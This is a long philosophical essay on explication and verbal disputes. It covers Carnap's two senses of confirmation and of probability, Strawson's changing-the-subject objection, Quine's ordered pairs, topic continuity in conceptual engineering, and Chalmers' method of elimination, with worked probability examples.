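- E makes H probable: P(H|E) is above some threshold, such as 1/2. Philosophers now call this absolute confirmation.
- E makes H more probable: P(H|E) is above P(H). This is incremental confirmation.

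Evidence can make a hypothesis much more probable while still leaving it improbable. For example, a positive test might raise the probability that a patient has a rare disease from one in a thousand to one in fifty.

An example with a fair die shows how this affects Hempel's argument. Someone throws the die out of sight and reports that the number is even. Let E be that report and H the hypothesis that the number is below 4.

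| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability given E | Made more probable? | Made probable (above 1/2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: the number is even | 1/2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| E and H: the number is 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | yes | no |
| H: the number is below 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | no | no |

If "confirms" means "makes more probable", the second step of the argument is sound. The report rules out the three odd numbers, none of which would have made "E and H" true, so the probability of "E and H" doubles. In general, P(E and H|E) is P(E and H) divided by P(E), so learning E raises the probability of "E and H" whenever E was not already certain and "E and H" had some chance of being true. But the third step fails. The report rules out 1 and 3, so only one of the three remaining numbers is below 4, and the probability of H falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

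Now suppose that "confirms" means "makes probable". The third step is then always sound, because a hypothesis can't be less probable than something that entails it. If "E and H" had a probability above 1/2, so would H. This time the second step fails, because the report makes E certain but raises the probability of "E and H" to only 1/3.

The argument therefore reaches its conclusion only if the meaning of "confirms" changes partway through. In Hempel's example, the report of a raven raises the probability of the combined claim "the object is a raven and Hooke's law holds", but it doesn't change the probability of Hooke's law itself, assuming that ravens are not evidence about springs.

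### A different way to split "confirms"

Carnap concluded that Hempel had slipped from one sense to the other without noticing. The slip is easy to make, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap admitted in the preface to his second edition that he himself had failed to keep the two senses apart in parts of the first.

Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, thinks this diagnosis is uncharitable and incomplete. It doesn't explain the converse consequence condition, because neither of Carnap's senses satisfies that condition in general. The die example shows this too. "The number is even or below 4" is true of every number except 5, and the report that the number is even raises its probability from 5/6 to 1. The stronger hypothesis "the number is below 4" entails it, but the same report makes this stronger hypothesis less probable. The second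 step of Hempel's argument was sound for "makes more probable" only because the stronger hypothesis there included the evidence.

Huber suggests instead that Hempel wanted a hypothesis to be both plausible and informative. A stronger hypothesis is more informative because it rules out more possibilities, and for the same reason it is less likely to be true. Newton's law covers planets as well as falling stones, so it can also be wrong about planets. The converse consequence condition makes sense if "confirms" means something like "shows to be informative", while the consequence condition makes sense if it means "shows to be plausible". On this reading, Hempel saw that the two aims conflict and gave up informativeness.

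Huber and Carnap disagree about what Hempel meant in 1945. The arithmetic of the die is the same whoever is right, but their disagreement shows that clarifying an explicandum involves some choice, since two careful readers separated the senses of the same word differently.

Carnap's two concepts do fairly well by his own criteria. They are as exact as the probabilities that go into them, they require only conditional probability, and they connect talk about evidence with statistics. They also let people measure how much a piece of evidence matters, for instance by subtracting P(H) from P(H|E). In the die example, this difference is +1/6 for "E and H" and -1/6 for H.

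These two concepts do least well on similarity to the ordinary one. If Hooke's law was already very probable, it is still very probable after someone reports a raven, so the raven confirms Hooke's law in the sense of "makes probable", though hardly anyone would describe it that way. Maher (2005), in an encyclopedia article on confirmation theory, says that none of the concepts confirmation theorists discuss is the same as the ordinary one, though he thinks these two are probably components of it. Carnap could accept this, since he never required the explicatum to fit every case.

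Banning the word "confirms" would also have exposed the fault in Hempel's argument, but only to someone with the right replacement. Restating the argument with "supports" or "is evidence for" would have led to the same absurd conclusion. The two probability conditions make the change of meaning visible.

### Two concepts of probability

These conditions rely on the word "probability", whose meaning was also disputed. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, Carnap (1955) wrote that if you ask scientists whether the word always has the same meaning in science, nearly all say yes, but they give two different answers when they have to state that meaning. Each side thinks its own concept is the only proper one, and neither is willing to give up the word.

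Carnap had already separated the two concepts in 1945. Probability₁ is the degree to which some evidence confirms a hypothesis, and probability₂ is the relative frequency with which something happens in the long run. Maher illustrates the difference with a coin that you know has either two heads or two tails. One natural answer is that the probability of heads is 1/2, and another is that it is either 0 or 1 but you don't know which. The first is right about probability₁, because your evidence favours neither side, and the second is right about probability₂, because the coin will land the same way every time.

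Some of the controversy was verbal. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had relied on a principle of indifference, which gives possible outcomes equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. In the 1920s R. A. Fisher, Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach developed theories of probability as frequency, and they objected strongly to this principle. Suppose you know that a die is heavily loaded but don't know which face it favours. It would be absurd to predict that all six faces will come up equally often. But Carnap argued that Laplace meant that someone with this evidence has no reason to be more confident of one face than of another, and should bet accordingly, not that the faces would come up equally often. The frequency theorists thought they had defined Laplace's concept more exactly, but they had replaced it with a different one.

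Some objections to the principle of indifference remained after people separated the two meanings. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys used a strong version of the principle to build a theory of inductive probability. Suppose an urn contains blue, red and yellow balls in unknown numbers. The evidence doesn't favour "blue" over "not blue", so the probability that the next ball is blue is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probability that it is red is also 1/2. That leaves 1/2 to divide equally between blue and yellow, so the probability of blue is 1/4. Carnap shared Jeffreys's interest in inductive probability, but he pointed out that a theory is inconsistent if it gives the same ball two different probabilities of being blue.

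Some people had understood the other side. Jeffreys and the economist John Maynard Keynes discussed the frequency concept and rejected it because they believed science needed only the inductive concept. Carnap replied that science needs both, and that each side was right about its own concept but wrong about the other's. He may well have been correct, but he was now taking part in a substantive dispute about what science needs, which the numbered words made easier to state.

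The dispute that mattered most in practice was about statistics. Suppose a company runs a drug trial. One statistician wants to report how probable it is, given the results, that the drug works. Another objects that the drug either works or doesn't, and would rather report how often a trial of this kind leads people to approve a useless drug. They can define their terms, agree on every calculation, and still disagree about which number the company should act on. This disagreement continued after Carnap drew his distinction. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) still covers classical, frequency, propensity, logical and subjective interpretations of probability side by side.

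### Why an explication is never correct

Carnap thought that it makes little sense to ask whether an explication is right, because the explicandum is inexact and there is nothing exact to compare the explicatum with. One can only ask whether the explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives. If someone asks for the product of 3 and 5, by contrast, anyone can check whether the answer is right, because both the question and the answer are exact.

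The definition of an explicatum can't settle this either. A zoologist can use the definition of Piscis to show that a whale isn't a Piscis, but not to show that zoologists ought to use the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Stein pointed out that people have to compare rival explicata in a language that none of the explicata belong to. This is less true of W. V. Quine's version of explication, which aims to eliminate the old concept.

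Carnap's own theory of probability₁ gives a clear case of rival explicata. Suppose someone will draw four balls, each of them black or white. There are 16 possible sequences of colours. Once each sequence has a starting probability, every other probability follows by arithmetic, but people can choose the starting probabilities in many ways. Carnap compared two of them:

- Equal sequences: each of the 16 sequences gets 1/16.
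- Equal totals: each possible number of black balls, from none to four, gets 1/5, and the sequences with that number share it equally.

Suppose the first three balls are black, white and black. Two sequences remain possible, one ending in black and one ending in white. If all sequences are equally probable at the start, the probability that the fourth ball is black is 1/2. If all totals are equally probable at the start, the sequence ending in black started with probability 1/20, because four sequences have three black balls, and the sequence ending in white started with probability 1/30, because six sequences have two. The probability that the fourth ball is black is therefore 1/20 divided by the sum of 1/20 and 1/30, which is 3/5.

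If the first three balls are all black, the equal-totals method gives 4/5 for another black ball. The equal-sequences method still gives 1/2, as it would after any three draws, so someone who used it would never learn from experience. This is an excellent reason to prefer equal totals, but it doesn't prove that "probability" meant equal totals all along. Other methods also allow people to learn, at different speeds. In 1950 Carnap was still looking for a single best method, but he later studied larger and larger classes of methods.

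A vague concept can also have several explicata, because people need it for different purposes. Mineralogists, following Friedrich Mohs, define hardness by which minerals scratch which. An engineer who wants to know how easily a steel plate dents needs a different concept, and neither is mistaken about hardness. The two senses of "confirms" also serve different purposes. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know whether the disease is probable, while a doctor choosing a test needs to know which test's result would change that probability most.

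People can also explicate a concept in stages, using the explicatum from one stage as the explicandum for the next. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the idea of a deductive argument through such stages, starting from debates in Plato's Academy. Aristotle first turned the practice of these debates into rules for a game of questions and answers. He then defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion results by necessity from what it assumes. Finally, he built a formal system that sorts certain patterns of argument into those that yield a conclusion and those that don't.

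The choice of concept is still not a matter of taste. If cold-blooded vertebrates with gills had nothing else in common, Piscis would have been a poor concept for zoology, however exact its definition. But a concept is useful only for some purpose, and people may have different purposes. The judges who classified the tomato did not use the botanists' concept of a fruit, because their purpose was legal rather than botanical.

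## The objection that replacing a concept changes the subject

Philosophers often want to explain an everyday concept, whereas the zoologists who replaced the everyday concept of fish weren't trying to explain it. In 1963 Peter Strawson, who studied how ordinary language works, wrote that giving such a philosopher an exact scientific concept is like handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. He argued that replacing the concept changes the subject and leaves the philosopher's original problem unsolved, but he had no objection to scientists replacing concepts for scientific purposes.

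Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs Strawson's objection as an argument about the puzzles people run into when they think about familiar concepts. This argument is more careful than the claim readers often take Strawson to be making, which is that exact concepts are irrelevant to philosophy.

### Why a better concept may not solve a puzzle

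Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that only one of them is wrong. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold and has no property of that kind. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is hard to believe.

Strawson thought that to solve such a puzzle, one must either find the faulty step or show that the conclusion is acceptable. One must also explain why the step seemed sound or the conclusion seemed unacceptable.

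The argument fails if we replace "warm" and "cold" with "high temperature" and "low temperature", because a thermometer can show that Jessica or Luke is mistaken. But it doesn't follow that either of them is mistaken about whether the plate is warm. Even if it did, that wouldn't explain why it seemed that both could be right. Pinder suggests that people use "warm" both to describe objects and to express their own sensations, whereas they use "temperature" only to describe objects. A concept designed for only one of these uses can't show how the puzzle arose, because it doesn't produce the puzzle.

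A replacement could stay closer to the everyday concept. Someone might define a thing as warm if it would cause a certain sensation in a typical healthy person at room temperature. Then Jessica and Luke can't both be right, and they both seemed right because each has an equal claim to be typical. But Strawson would say that anyone who writes this definition must first notice that judgments of warmth depend on what is typical. That observation would solve the puzzle without a new concept.

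The puzzle may have a simpler solution if "warm" has one sense for objects and another for sensations. The argument then fails in the first sense because Jessica or Luke is wrong, and in the second because the plate can be warm to her and cold to him without conflict. Anyone who also explains why people confuse the two senses has done what Strawson asked. Carnap did this for Hempel's argument when he separated two senses of "confirms". An exact concept can therefore meet Strawson's standard if people use it to examine the old word and not just to avoid it.

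### Carnap's pocketknife

Carnap replied in the same volume that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, crude but useful for a hundred purposes. When it is too crude for a particular job, people make a special tool. A bacteriologist uses a microtome to cut very thin slices, and nobody accuses them of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports Carnap's method but thinks this reply to Strawson fails. Nobody would criticise the bacteriologist for using a microtome, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Someone puzzled about warmth or knowledge is more like a person who wants to learn to use the pocketknife, and a microtome doesn't help with that. Carnap's comparison does answer Strawson when the problem isn't about the everyday concept. For example, astronomers redefined "planet" because they wanted a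 principled way to classify objects in space, not because they were trying to work out why the everyday concept was puzzling.

Carnap also argued that people don't understand their own words as well as they think, and cited Zeno's paradoxes of motion. In one, a runner has to cover half of a distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems the runner can never arrive. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* (Schroeder and Preston 2019) answers that ordinary talk of motion caused no trouble until a philosopher misinterpreted it. People can use a word perfectly well without being able to explain its meaning correctly.

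Even so, Zeno seems to be a better example for Carnap than they allow. Kemp (2023), in *Carnap, Quine, and Williamson*, notes that nobody could give a satisfying answer to the paradoxes until the nineteenth century, when mathematicians defined concepts such as the limit exactly. Suppose the runner takes half a minute over the first half of the distance, a quarter of a minute over the next quarter, and so on. The running total gets as close to one minute as anyone likes but never exceeds it, so the whole run takes one minute. Zeno's argument seemed sound because people naturally assume that infinitely many stretches must take infinitely long. With the exact concept, they can see that this assumption is false and still ask Zeno's own question of whether the runner arrives.

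### Quine's ordered pairs

Quine went further than Carnap and wrote that "explication is elimination". His model example was the ordered pair, which mathematicians use to treat two things as one when their order matters. They can describe fatherhood, for example, as the class of all pairs of a father and his child, which includes the pair (Abraham, Isaac) but not (Isaac, Abraham). It is hard to say what sort of thing such a pair is. The philosopher Charles Peirce had called it a mental diagram made of two images, one marked "first" and the other "second".

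Quine thought that mathematicians need only one thing from ordered pairs. If ⟨x, y⟩ is the pair of x and y, the requirement is:

If ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩, then x = z and y = w.

Anything that satisfies this condition will do, and very different things satisfy it. Here are two ways to construct pairs of whole numbers:

- As sets: ⟨x, y⟩ is {{x}, {x, y}}, a construction by the mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski. Then ⟨1, 2⟩ is {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets.
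- As numbers: ⟨x, y⟩ is 2^x × 3^y. Then ⟨1, 2⟩ is 18 and ⟨2, 1⟩ is 12. Every number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone who is given 18 can recover 1 and 2 in the right order.

The pair ⟨1, 2⟩ is a set in the first construction and an even number in the second. Quine called such differences "don't-cares" because they have no bearing on what anyone wants from a pair. Neither construction is the correct one. Mathematicians no longer need to ask what an ordered pair really is, since they can do everything they wanted to do with pairs without an answer. *Quine on Explication* (Raab, 2021) interprets Quine as eliminating a troublesome way of speaking, though some object must still serve as the pair.

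This is a good answer to Strawson when people can list everything they need from a word. Quine admitted that the requirement on ordered pairs is unusually short and explicit, and mathematicians had introduced the notion deliberately to meet it. The list is less obvious for numbers. Raab recounts that Carnap thought an account of numbers must cover "the number of my fingers is 10" as well as "3 + 2 = 5". Bertrand Russell had made a similar demand. Quine replied that this demand adds nothing, because people can count with any endless sequence that has a first member and continues one step at a time.

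Nobody has such a list for "person". Schroeder and Preston discuss the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a machine that turns one person into two indiscernible copies. They hold that there is no correct answer to whether both copies are the original person, and that this is not a defect in a concept that suits people's actual needs. Quine thought that "person", like most words, "goes vague in contexts where it has not been needed" (quoted by Kemp). When a need arises, he added, people adopt a convention or receive a disguised one from the Supreme Court. A court might rule that the two copies jointly own the original's house. But someone about to enter the machine may want to know whether they will survive, and they couldn't learn that from the ruling.

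### Keeping the old concept in use

The tension between similarity and fruitfulness is a version of an older problem called the paradox of analysis. An account that matches a concept exactly seems to tell people nothing new, so an account that does tell them something new seems not to match. Carnap avoided the paradox by not requiring an exact match. But people still need a reason to treat a new concept as a replacement for a particular old one. Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest that the reason might be a "continuity of purposes", which they say philosophers have hardly explored.

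One of their examples, though not strictly an explication, shows how much can change while a purpose stays the same. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted what Bordeaux wines would cost once mature, using only summer temperatures, rain at harvest and rainfall the previous winter. His formula leaves out the taste and smell that experts rely on, but it predicts prices better than they do. It would be odd to accuse Ashenfelter of changing the subject, since he and the experts were answering the same question about price. But someone who wanted to know what makes a wine good would have learned much less from him.

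Strawson's main objection also depends on whether people give up the old concept. Pinder calls an explication full if people stop using the old concept in the theoretical work that the new one is for, and partial if they go on using both. A physicist who has fully explicated "warmer" may still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. The objection applies only to full explication, because if both "warm" and "temperature" are available, anyone can still state the puzzle about the plate and use one concept to study the other.

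Maher's reply to Strawson relies on keeping both the ordinary concept and the exact one. He recommends checking whether a sentence of ordinary language is true by writing a corresponding sentence with exact concepts and finding out whether that one is true. Writing the exact sentence often shows that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, they will probably match in this one. One can also translate a proof of the exact sentence back into ordinary words and see whether it is still convincing.

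He applies this to a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod, that finding something that is both F and G makes it more probable that all Fs are G. A black raven, for instance, would make it more probable that all ravens are black. Anyone who tries to state this exactly soon finds that it depends on what people already know. Suppose you are equally likely to have landed on either of two islands, each with 1,000 birds. One island has 10 ravens, all black. The other has 500 ravens, 499 black and one white. The first bird you happen to see is a black raven. You were about 50 times as likely to see one on the second island, so the probability that all the ravens on your island are black falls from 1/2 to about 2%.

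Nicod had not specified any background knowledge. Hempel and the statistician I. J. Good had disagreed about the case in which there is none, and Maher considered that case. He defined an exact concept of confirmation, proved that Nicod's claim is false for that concept, and argued that the proof also makes sense in ordinary terms.

Schroeder and Preston pose a dilemma for this method. If the exact concept differs from the ordinary one in a way that affects the proof, then the proof shows nothing about the ordinary one. If it doesn't, one could have argued about the ordinary concept directly, and the published argument need not include the exact one. The first part is a fair warning, but the second is less convincing, because people may need an exact concept to find an argument that they could afterwards state without it. The example of the islands needs only simple arithmetic, yet Nicod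 left out the background knowledge it depends on.

Experiments can test how well an exact concept matches the ordinary one. In a study by the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, which Pinder describes, people learned how many black and white balls were in each of two urns. They then watched someone draw balls from one urn, without knowing which, and judged how well each urn would explain the results. Schupbach compared their judgments with several formulas for how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e. This formula came closest:

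[P(h|e) − P(h|not e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|not e)]

The result is −1 if the evidence rules out the hypothesis, and 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the evidence. Strawson could say that the experiment, not the formula, taught people about the ordinary concept of explanation. But Schupbach needed exact formulas to compare with people's judgments.

### Topic continuity

Strawson's objection has returned in conceptual engineering, the field in which philosophers assess concepts and propose to repair, replace or abandon them. They call it the problem of topic continuity, and they ask how far people can change a concept before they are talking about something else.

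Sally Haslanger, who has proposed new definitions of gender and race for use in social criticism, holds that a revised term keeps its topic if it keeps its central functions, such as helping to explain the things that people used the old term to describe. Michael Prinzing similarly argues that a concept survives revision if it still serves the same function. Both answers resemble Dutilh Novaes and Reck's continuity of purposes. But everyday words usually have several functions. "Temperature" keeps one function of "warm" and drops another, so whether it changes the subject depends on which function is central, and a heating engineer and someone who is shivering might disagree about that.

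Herman Cappelen argues from how people report what others have said. Suppose a tenant in Oslo and a tenant in Lagos each say that rents are high. Although they apply different standards, we can truthfully report that both said rents are high. Cappelen concludes that people can say the same thing, and stay on the same topic, even if their words differ somewhat in meaning. This is plausible, but the test is easy to pass. Koch's two prime ministers would pass it, since a newspaper could truthfully report that both called for "a strong signal", although they meant opposite things.

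Sarah Sawyer distinguishes a concept from the meaning of the word that expresses it. The meaning can change as people come to describe a thing differently, while the concept remains the same because it is still a concept of that thing. People once described whales as large fish and now describe them as mammals, but they have been thinking about whales all along. The distinction works well for whales, which people could point to throughout, but it is harder to apply to knowledge. Pinder notes that philosophers who replace the concept of knowledge to study knowledge itself would need evidence that the new term still refers to the same thing. To get it, they may already need some independent grasp of what knowledge is.

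### Which of the old questions can people still ask?

A more practical check is to list the questions that people asked with the old word and try to ask each of them in the new terms. Pinder does something like this with an old argument for scepticism. A person sitting in an armchair could be having a vivid dream that is indistinguishable from really sitting there. They therefore don't know that they aren't dreaming, and so they don't know that they are sitting in an armchair. He considers several replacements for "knowledge":

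- Tacit knowledge is information stored in a part of the mind such as the visual system, whether or not it is true. The visual system can hold information about the armchair even if the person can't rule out a dream. The argument no longer looks sound, but nobody has learned why it did.
- Reliabilist knowledge depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief. A person who is awake may have formed the belief reliably even though a dream would seem the same to them. The argument again stops working without any explanation of its appeal.
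- Contextualist knowledge depends on standards that vary with the conversation. Talk of dreams raises the standard, and by the higher standard the person doesn't know that they are in an armchair. By everyday standards they do. One can still state the old argument, and the mistake would lie in not noticing that the standard had changed.

Only the contextualist replacement could solve the puzzle by itself, and only if its account of the changing standards is right. The reliabilist concept might help someone who keeps the ordinary concept and argues from the similarities between the two. The concept of tacit knowledge may be the one a psychologist needs.

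The check also depends on which questions people care about. A philosopher who wants to classify states such as belief and knowledge doesn't need to preserve the puzzle about dreams, and Pinder thinks the charge of changing the subject would rarely apply to such a project. It would apply if the philosopher replaced knowledge with truth, which isn't a state a person can be in.

Someone who still wants an answer to a question that the new terms can't express should keep the old word for that purpose or find another way to ask. No mathematician needs to know whether the pair of 1 and 2 is really an even number. But a person about to enter Parfit's machine has a reason to ask whether they will survive, even if a court has replaced "same person" with rules about property. Their question may turn out to be confused, but we can't conclude that just because the court's terms can't express it.

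## Chalmers' test: bar the word and see what disagreement remains

We can test whether the question about Parfit's machine is confused by asking the person about to enter it to restate the question without "survive" or "same person". Chalmers turned this kind of request into a general test for disputes, called the method of elimination. We bar the contested word and look for a substantive disagreement that was part of the original dispute.

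James didn't need this test for the squirrel, because the two meanings of "going round" are easy to describe. Often, though, nobody can define the contested word, and finding out what a whole community means by it would take a survey. The method of elimination works without a definition or a survey. Chalmers hoped that diagnosing verbal disputes would work like "a sort of universal acid" in philosophy, either dissolving a disagreement or reducing it to whatever the parties fundamentally disagree about.

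### The steps of the test

Suppose two people disagree about a sentence, and someone suspects that they only mean different things by one of its words. The test then goes like this:

1. Bar the word. To save time, also bar any words that both people accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the two people still disagree. The disagreement must not be verbal, and it must be part of the original one.
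3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of words in which to state a real disagreement.
4. If it isn't clear whether the new disagreement is verbal, bar the suspect word in the new sentence and start again.

Two people who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. They don't mean different things by "neck" or "knife", so their original dispute was substantive. James's campers have nothing left to argue about once they give up the word "round", because they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

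The people arguing about Simpson may also have an unrelated disagreement about baseball, so Chalmers has to explain what makes one disagreement part of another. The new sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the old one, and "he slashed her neck" doesn't mean "he is a murderer". On a strict reading, people must disagree about the old sentence at least partly because they disagree about the new one. A looser reading is easier to apply. If two reasonable people came to accept the new sentence, they would both accept the old one, and likewise if they both rejected it. The sentence about her neck passes this looser test, since two people who agreed about what Simpson did would presumably agree about whether he was a murderer.

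This looser condition lets in too many disagreements, because people can also come to agree about a sentence by settling what its words mean. Suppose two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, and both accept that the president of the astronomical society decides how to use "planet". If they disagree about who the president is, finding out could settle their dispute about Pluto. Their disagreement about the president is substantive, but it isn't about Pluto. Chalmers excludes any disagreement that affects the original dispute only through the word's meaning. Otherwise hardly any dispute would count as wholly verbal, since there is usually some fact, such as a dictionary definition, that would get the two sides to agree.

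The looser condition can still mislead. Chalmers describes the problem abstractly, but an example is easy to construct. Jo says that a neighbour is rich, and Mo says she isn't. Jo calls anyone with more than a million pounds rich, Mo requires ten million, and they agree that her wealth is between the two. They also disagree about her company, which Jo thinks is thriving and Mo thinks is failing. If Jo learned that it was failing, he would conclude that she had less than a million. If Mo learned that it was thriving, he would conclude that she had more than ten million. Agreeing about the company would therefore make them agree about whether she is rich, whichever of them was right about the company, even though their present dispute over "rich" is purely verbal.

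Chalmers thinks such cases are uncommon and do little harm, since the test at least directs Jo and Mo to something they really disagree about. He relies more on the opposite result, that a dispute is verbal if no suitable sentence exists. In practice, though, people can only report that they looked for one and failed, which is weak evidence if the subject is difficult and they looked for only ten minutes.

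The test can't define a verbal dispute, because anyone who applies it must already be able to judge whether the disagreement that remains is verbal. Chalmers offers it as a way to judge unclear cases by clear ones. For example, people who can't tell whether they mean the same thing by "murderer" can usually tell whether they mean the same thing by "knife".

### Free will in numbered words

Many disputes in philosophy have the form "What is X?", with each side giving its own answer. For these disputes, Chalmers has a special version of the test called the subscript gambit. The parties bar the word X and introduce two new words, X₁ and X₂, defined by the two answers. They then ask whether they disagree about anything they can state with the new words, and whether settling that disagreement would at least partly settle the original dispute. Carnap's probability₁ and probability₂ are an earlier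 example.

Chalmers' main example is free will. Determinism is the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think they could not. A compatibilist might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), while an incompatibilist might say that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom₂).

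Now suppose that determinism is true and that a man steals a bicycle because he wants it. Nobody forces him, but events from before he was born led inevitably to his wanting the bicycle and taking it. The thief has freedom₁ and lacks freedom₂, and both sides can agree on that. Whether they still disagree about anything else depends on who they are. Anna and Clara are compatibilists, and Ben and Dan are incompatibilists:

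| Claim about the thief | Anna | Ben | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He did what he wanted (freedom₁) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| He was the ultimate origin of his choice (freedom₂) | no | no | no | no |
| It is reasonable to blame him if that discourages theft | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| He deserves punishment even if it does no good | yes | no | no | no |
| He had free will | yes | no | yes | no |

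Anna and Ben disagree about whether the thief deserves punishment. They both think free will is whatever a person needs to be fully responsible for an action. Anna thinks freedom₁ is enough, and Ben thinks a person needs freedom₂. If they came to agree about what the thief deserves, they would also agree about whether he had free will, so their disagreement about punishment is part of the original one about free will.

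They should then bar "deserves" as well. Anna might turn out to mean only that the law permits the punishment, which Ben never denied. But if they still disagree about whether it would be right to make the thief suffer when nobody would benefit, their dispute is substantive. It is also narrower than the original one, and they no longer need to discuss what free will is.

Clara and Dan have no such disagreement. They agree that freedom₁ makes people responsible in a limited way, enough to justify blame as a deterrent, and that retribution would require freedom₂. They could also agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and that freedom₂ would be more valuable. Clara uses "free will" to mean the freedom that limited responsibility requires, while Dan uses it to mean the freedom that full responsibility requires. Their dispute is verbal, even though they use the same sentences about free will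 as Anna and Ben.

Chalmers suggests that Anna and Ben's result might fit Peter Strawson (the critic of explication) and his son Galen, and that Clara and Dan's might fit J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom. Others, such as John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, might still disagree about whether the thief could have done otherwise. Whether the debate about free will is verbal therefore depends on which philosophers are disagreeing, and people who dismiss the whole debate as a quarrel over words are making a claim about a great many pairs of philosophers.

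Yudkowsky's taboo forbids new labels, but the subscript gambit depends on them. Anna and Ben can use "freedom₁" safely because they can return to an agreed definition that doesn't contain "free will". The labels would be less safe if the definitions were unclear. For example, two incompatibilists might both accept the phrase "ultimate origin" but mean different things by it, and they would then have to bar that phrase too.

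The two methods also differ in what they allow people to say once the word is banned. Yudkowsky asks them to describe what an observer would see and the mechanism behind it. Anna and Ben agree about everything observable about the thief, so under a strict taboo they might have nothing to say to each other. Chalmers lets them keep using moral words other than the ones in dispute, so his test can uncover a moral disagreement that descriptions of events would leave out.

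### Physicalism and justification

The paper grew out of a talk that Chalmers gave in 2005 at a Bowling Green State University conference on how to define physicalism, which is roughly the view that everything is physical. In *65,536 Definitions of Physicalism*, Chalmers presented a definition that says everything of one kind and type stands in some relation to things of another kind and type. The two kinds, the two types and the relation are blanks for people to fill in. He listed eight options for the first kind, including properties, facts, events and laws. Someone who chooses properties then has four options for their type. Two people can therefore easily mean different things by "physicalism" even before anyone has said what counts as physical.

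Janice Dowell and Jessica Wilson's disagreement about physicalism provides a test case. They agreed that if physicalism is true, the properties in a completed physics fix everything else about the world. Wilson, unlike Dowell, also required that none of those properties be mental. We can call Dowell's version physicalism₁ and Wilson's physicalism₂. Both could then agree that if physicists one day had to add consciousness to their list of basic properties, next to mass and charge, physicalism₁ could still be true but physicalism₂ would be false.

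Chalmers finds it hard to say what they would still disagree about. They might disagree about which version matters more, or about which one the people in a particular debate have in mind. Those are real questions about values and about a group of philosophers, but not about what the world is made of. In the slides for another talk, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers lists several things that people might want physicalism to imply, such as that physics is the ultimate comprehensive science or that there is nothing "spooky" about the mind. If physics had to include consciousness as a basic property, it could still be comprehensive, but the mind might still seem spooky. People who care about different implications therefore have reason to prefer different definitions.

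Philosophers who study knowledge have a similar dispute about when a belief is justified. Suppose a woman believes that the room is at 20 degrees because her thermometer, which has always worked, reads 20. She doesn't know that it got stuck there yesterday. Some philosophers hold that her belief is justified because it rests on evidence available to her. Others disagree, because they think a justified belief must come from a method that tends to produce true beliefs. With numbered words, her belief is justified₁ but not justified₂. Both sides can agree that she reasoned well and that she relied on a broken thermometer, and many pairs of philosophers may then have nothing left to dispute.

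Chalmers regards William Alston's book *Beyond "Justification"* as a long application of the method of elimination. Alston thought philosophers would do better without the word "justification", so he proposed that they drop it and study the various good features a belief can have, such as resting on adequate evidence or coming from a reliable source. This goes further than the test requires, since people who bar a word for one conversation can use it again afterwards in one of its senses.

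### Asking which property can do the job

Chalmers concludes from these cases that people should replace the question "What is X?" with the question of what they want X for, and then find out which properties could do that job. He calls the job a role. It might be to explain something or to determine what people ought to do.

Linguists, for example, distinguish semantics, which concerns what expressions mean, from pragmatics, which concerns what people convey by using them, but they disagree about where to draw the line. "Poor but honest" suggests a contrast that "poor and honest" does not, although both descriptions are true of the same people. The word "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it. If "semantic" covers whatever convention attaches to an expression, it includes the contrast in "but" and excludes who "I" refers to. If it covers whatever affects the truth of what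 someone says, it includes who "I" refers to and excludes the contrast. It matters very little which of these is really semantics, because the first definition is useful for explaining what a learner of English has to memorise and the second for explaining when people's statements are true.

Chalmers expects most philosophical words to have several roles, each best filled by a different property, and he thinks the same is true of "gene". He still thinks some work on concepts is worthwhile. He counts the analysis of the concept of a limit as substantive progress, because mathematicians needed something that could fill several roles, such as defining derivatives and continuous functions, and they found it.

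Chalmers gives the same advice to philosophers who say they don't care about our concept of X, only about what X really is. Ruth Millikan explains meaning in terms of biological function, which depends on history. One can object that a creature that came into existence by accident, with no history, could still say meaningful things. He thinks Millikan doesn't need to answer this objection, and could instead say that she isn't concerned with what meaning really is, and that the property she describes explains much of what people wanted meaning to explain.

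The words people use to describe roles may also be ambiguous, in which case they have to repeat the procedure. A more serious limit is that some people can't say what they want a concept for. A linguist usually can, but someone about to enter Parfit's machine may only be able to say that they want to know whether they will survive.

### "But which one is really X?"

Clara and Dan might keep arguing, saying that they agree about everything freedom₁ and freedom₂ involve but still disagree about which one is freedom.

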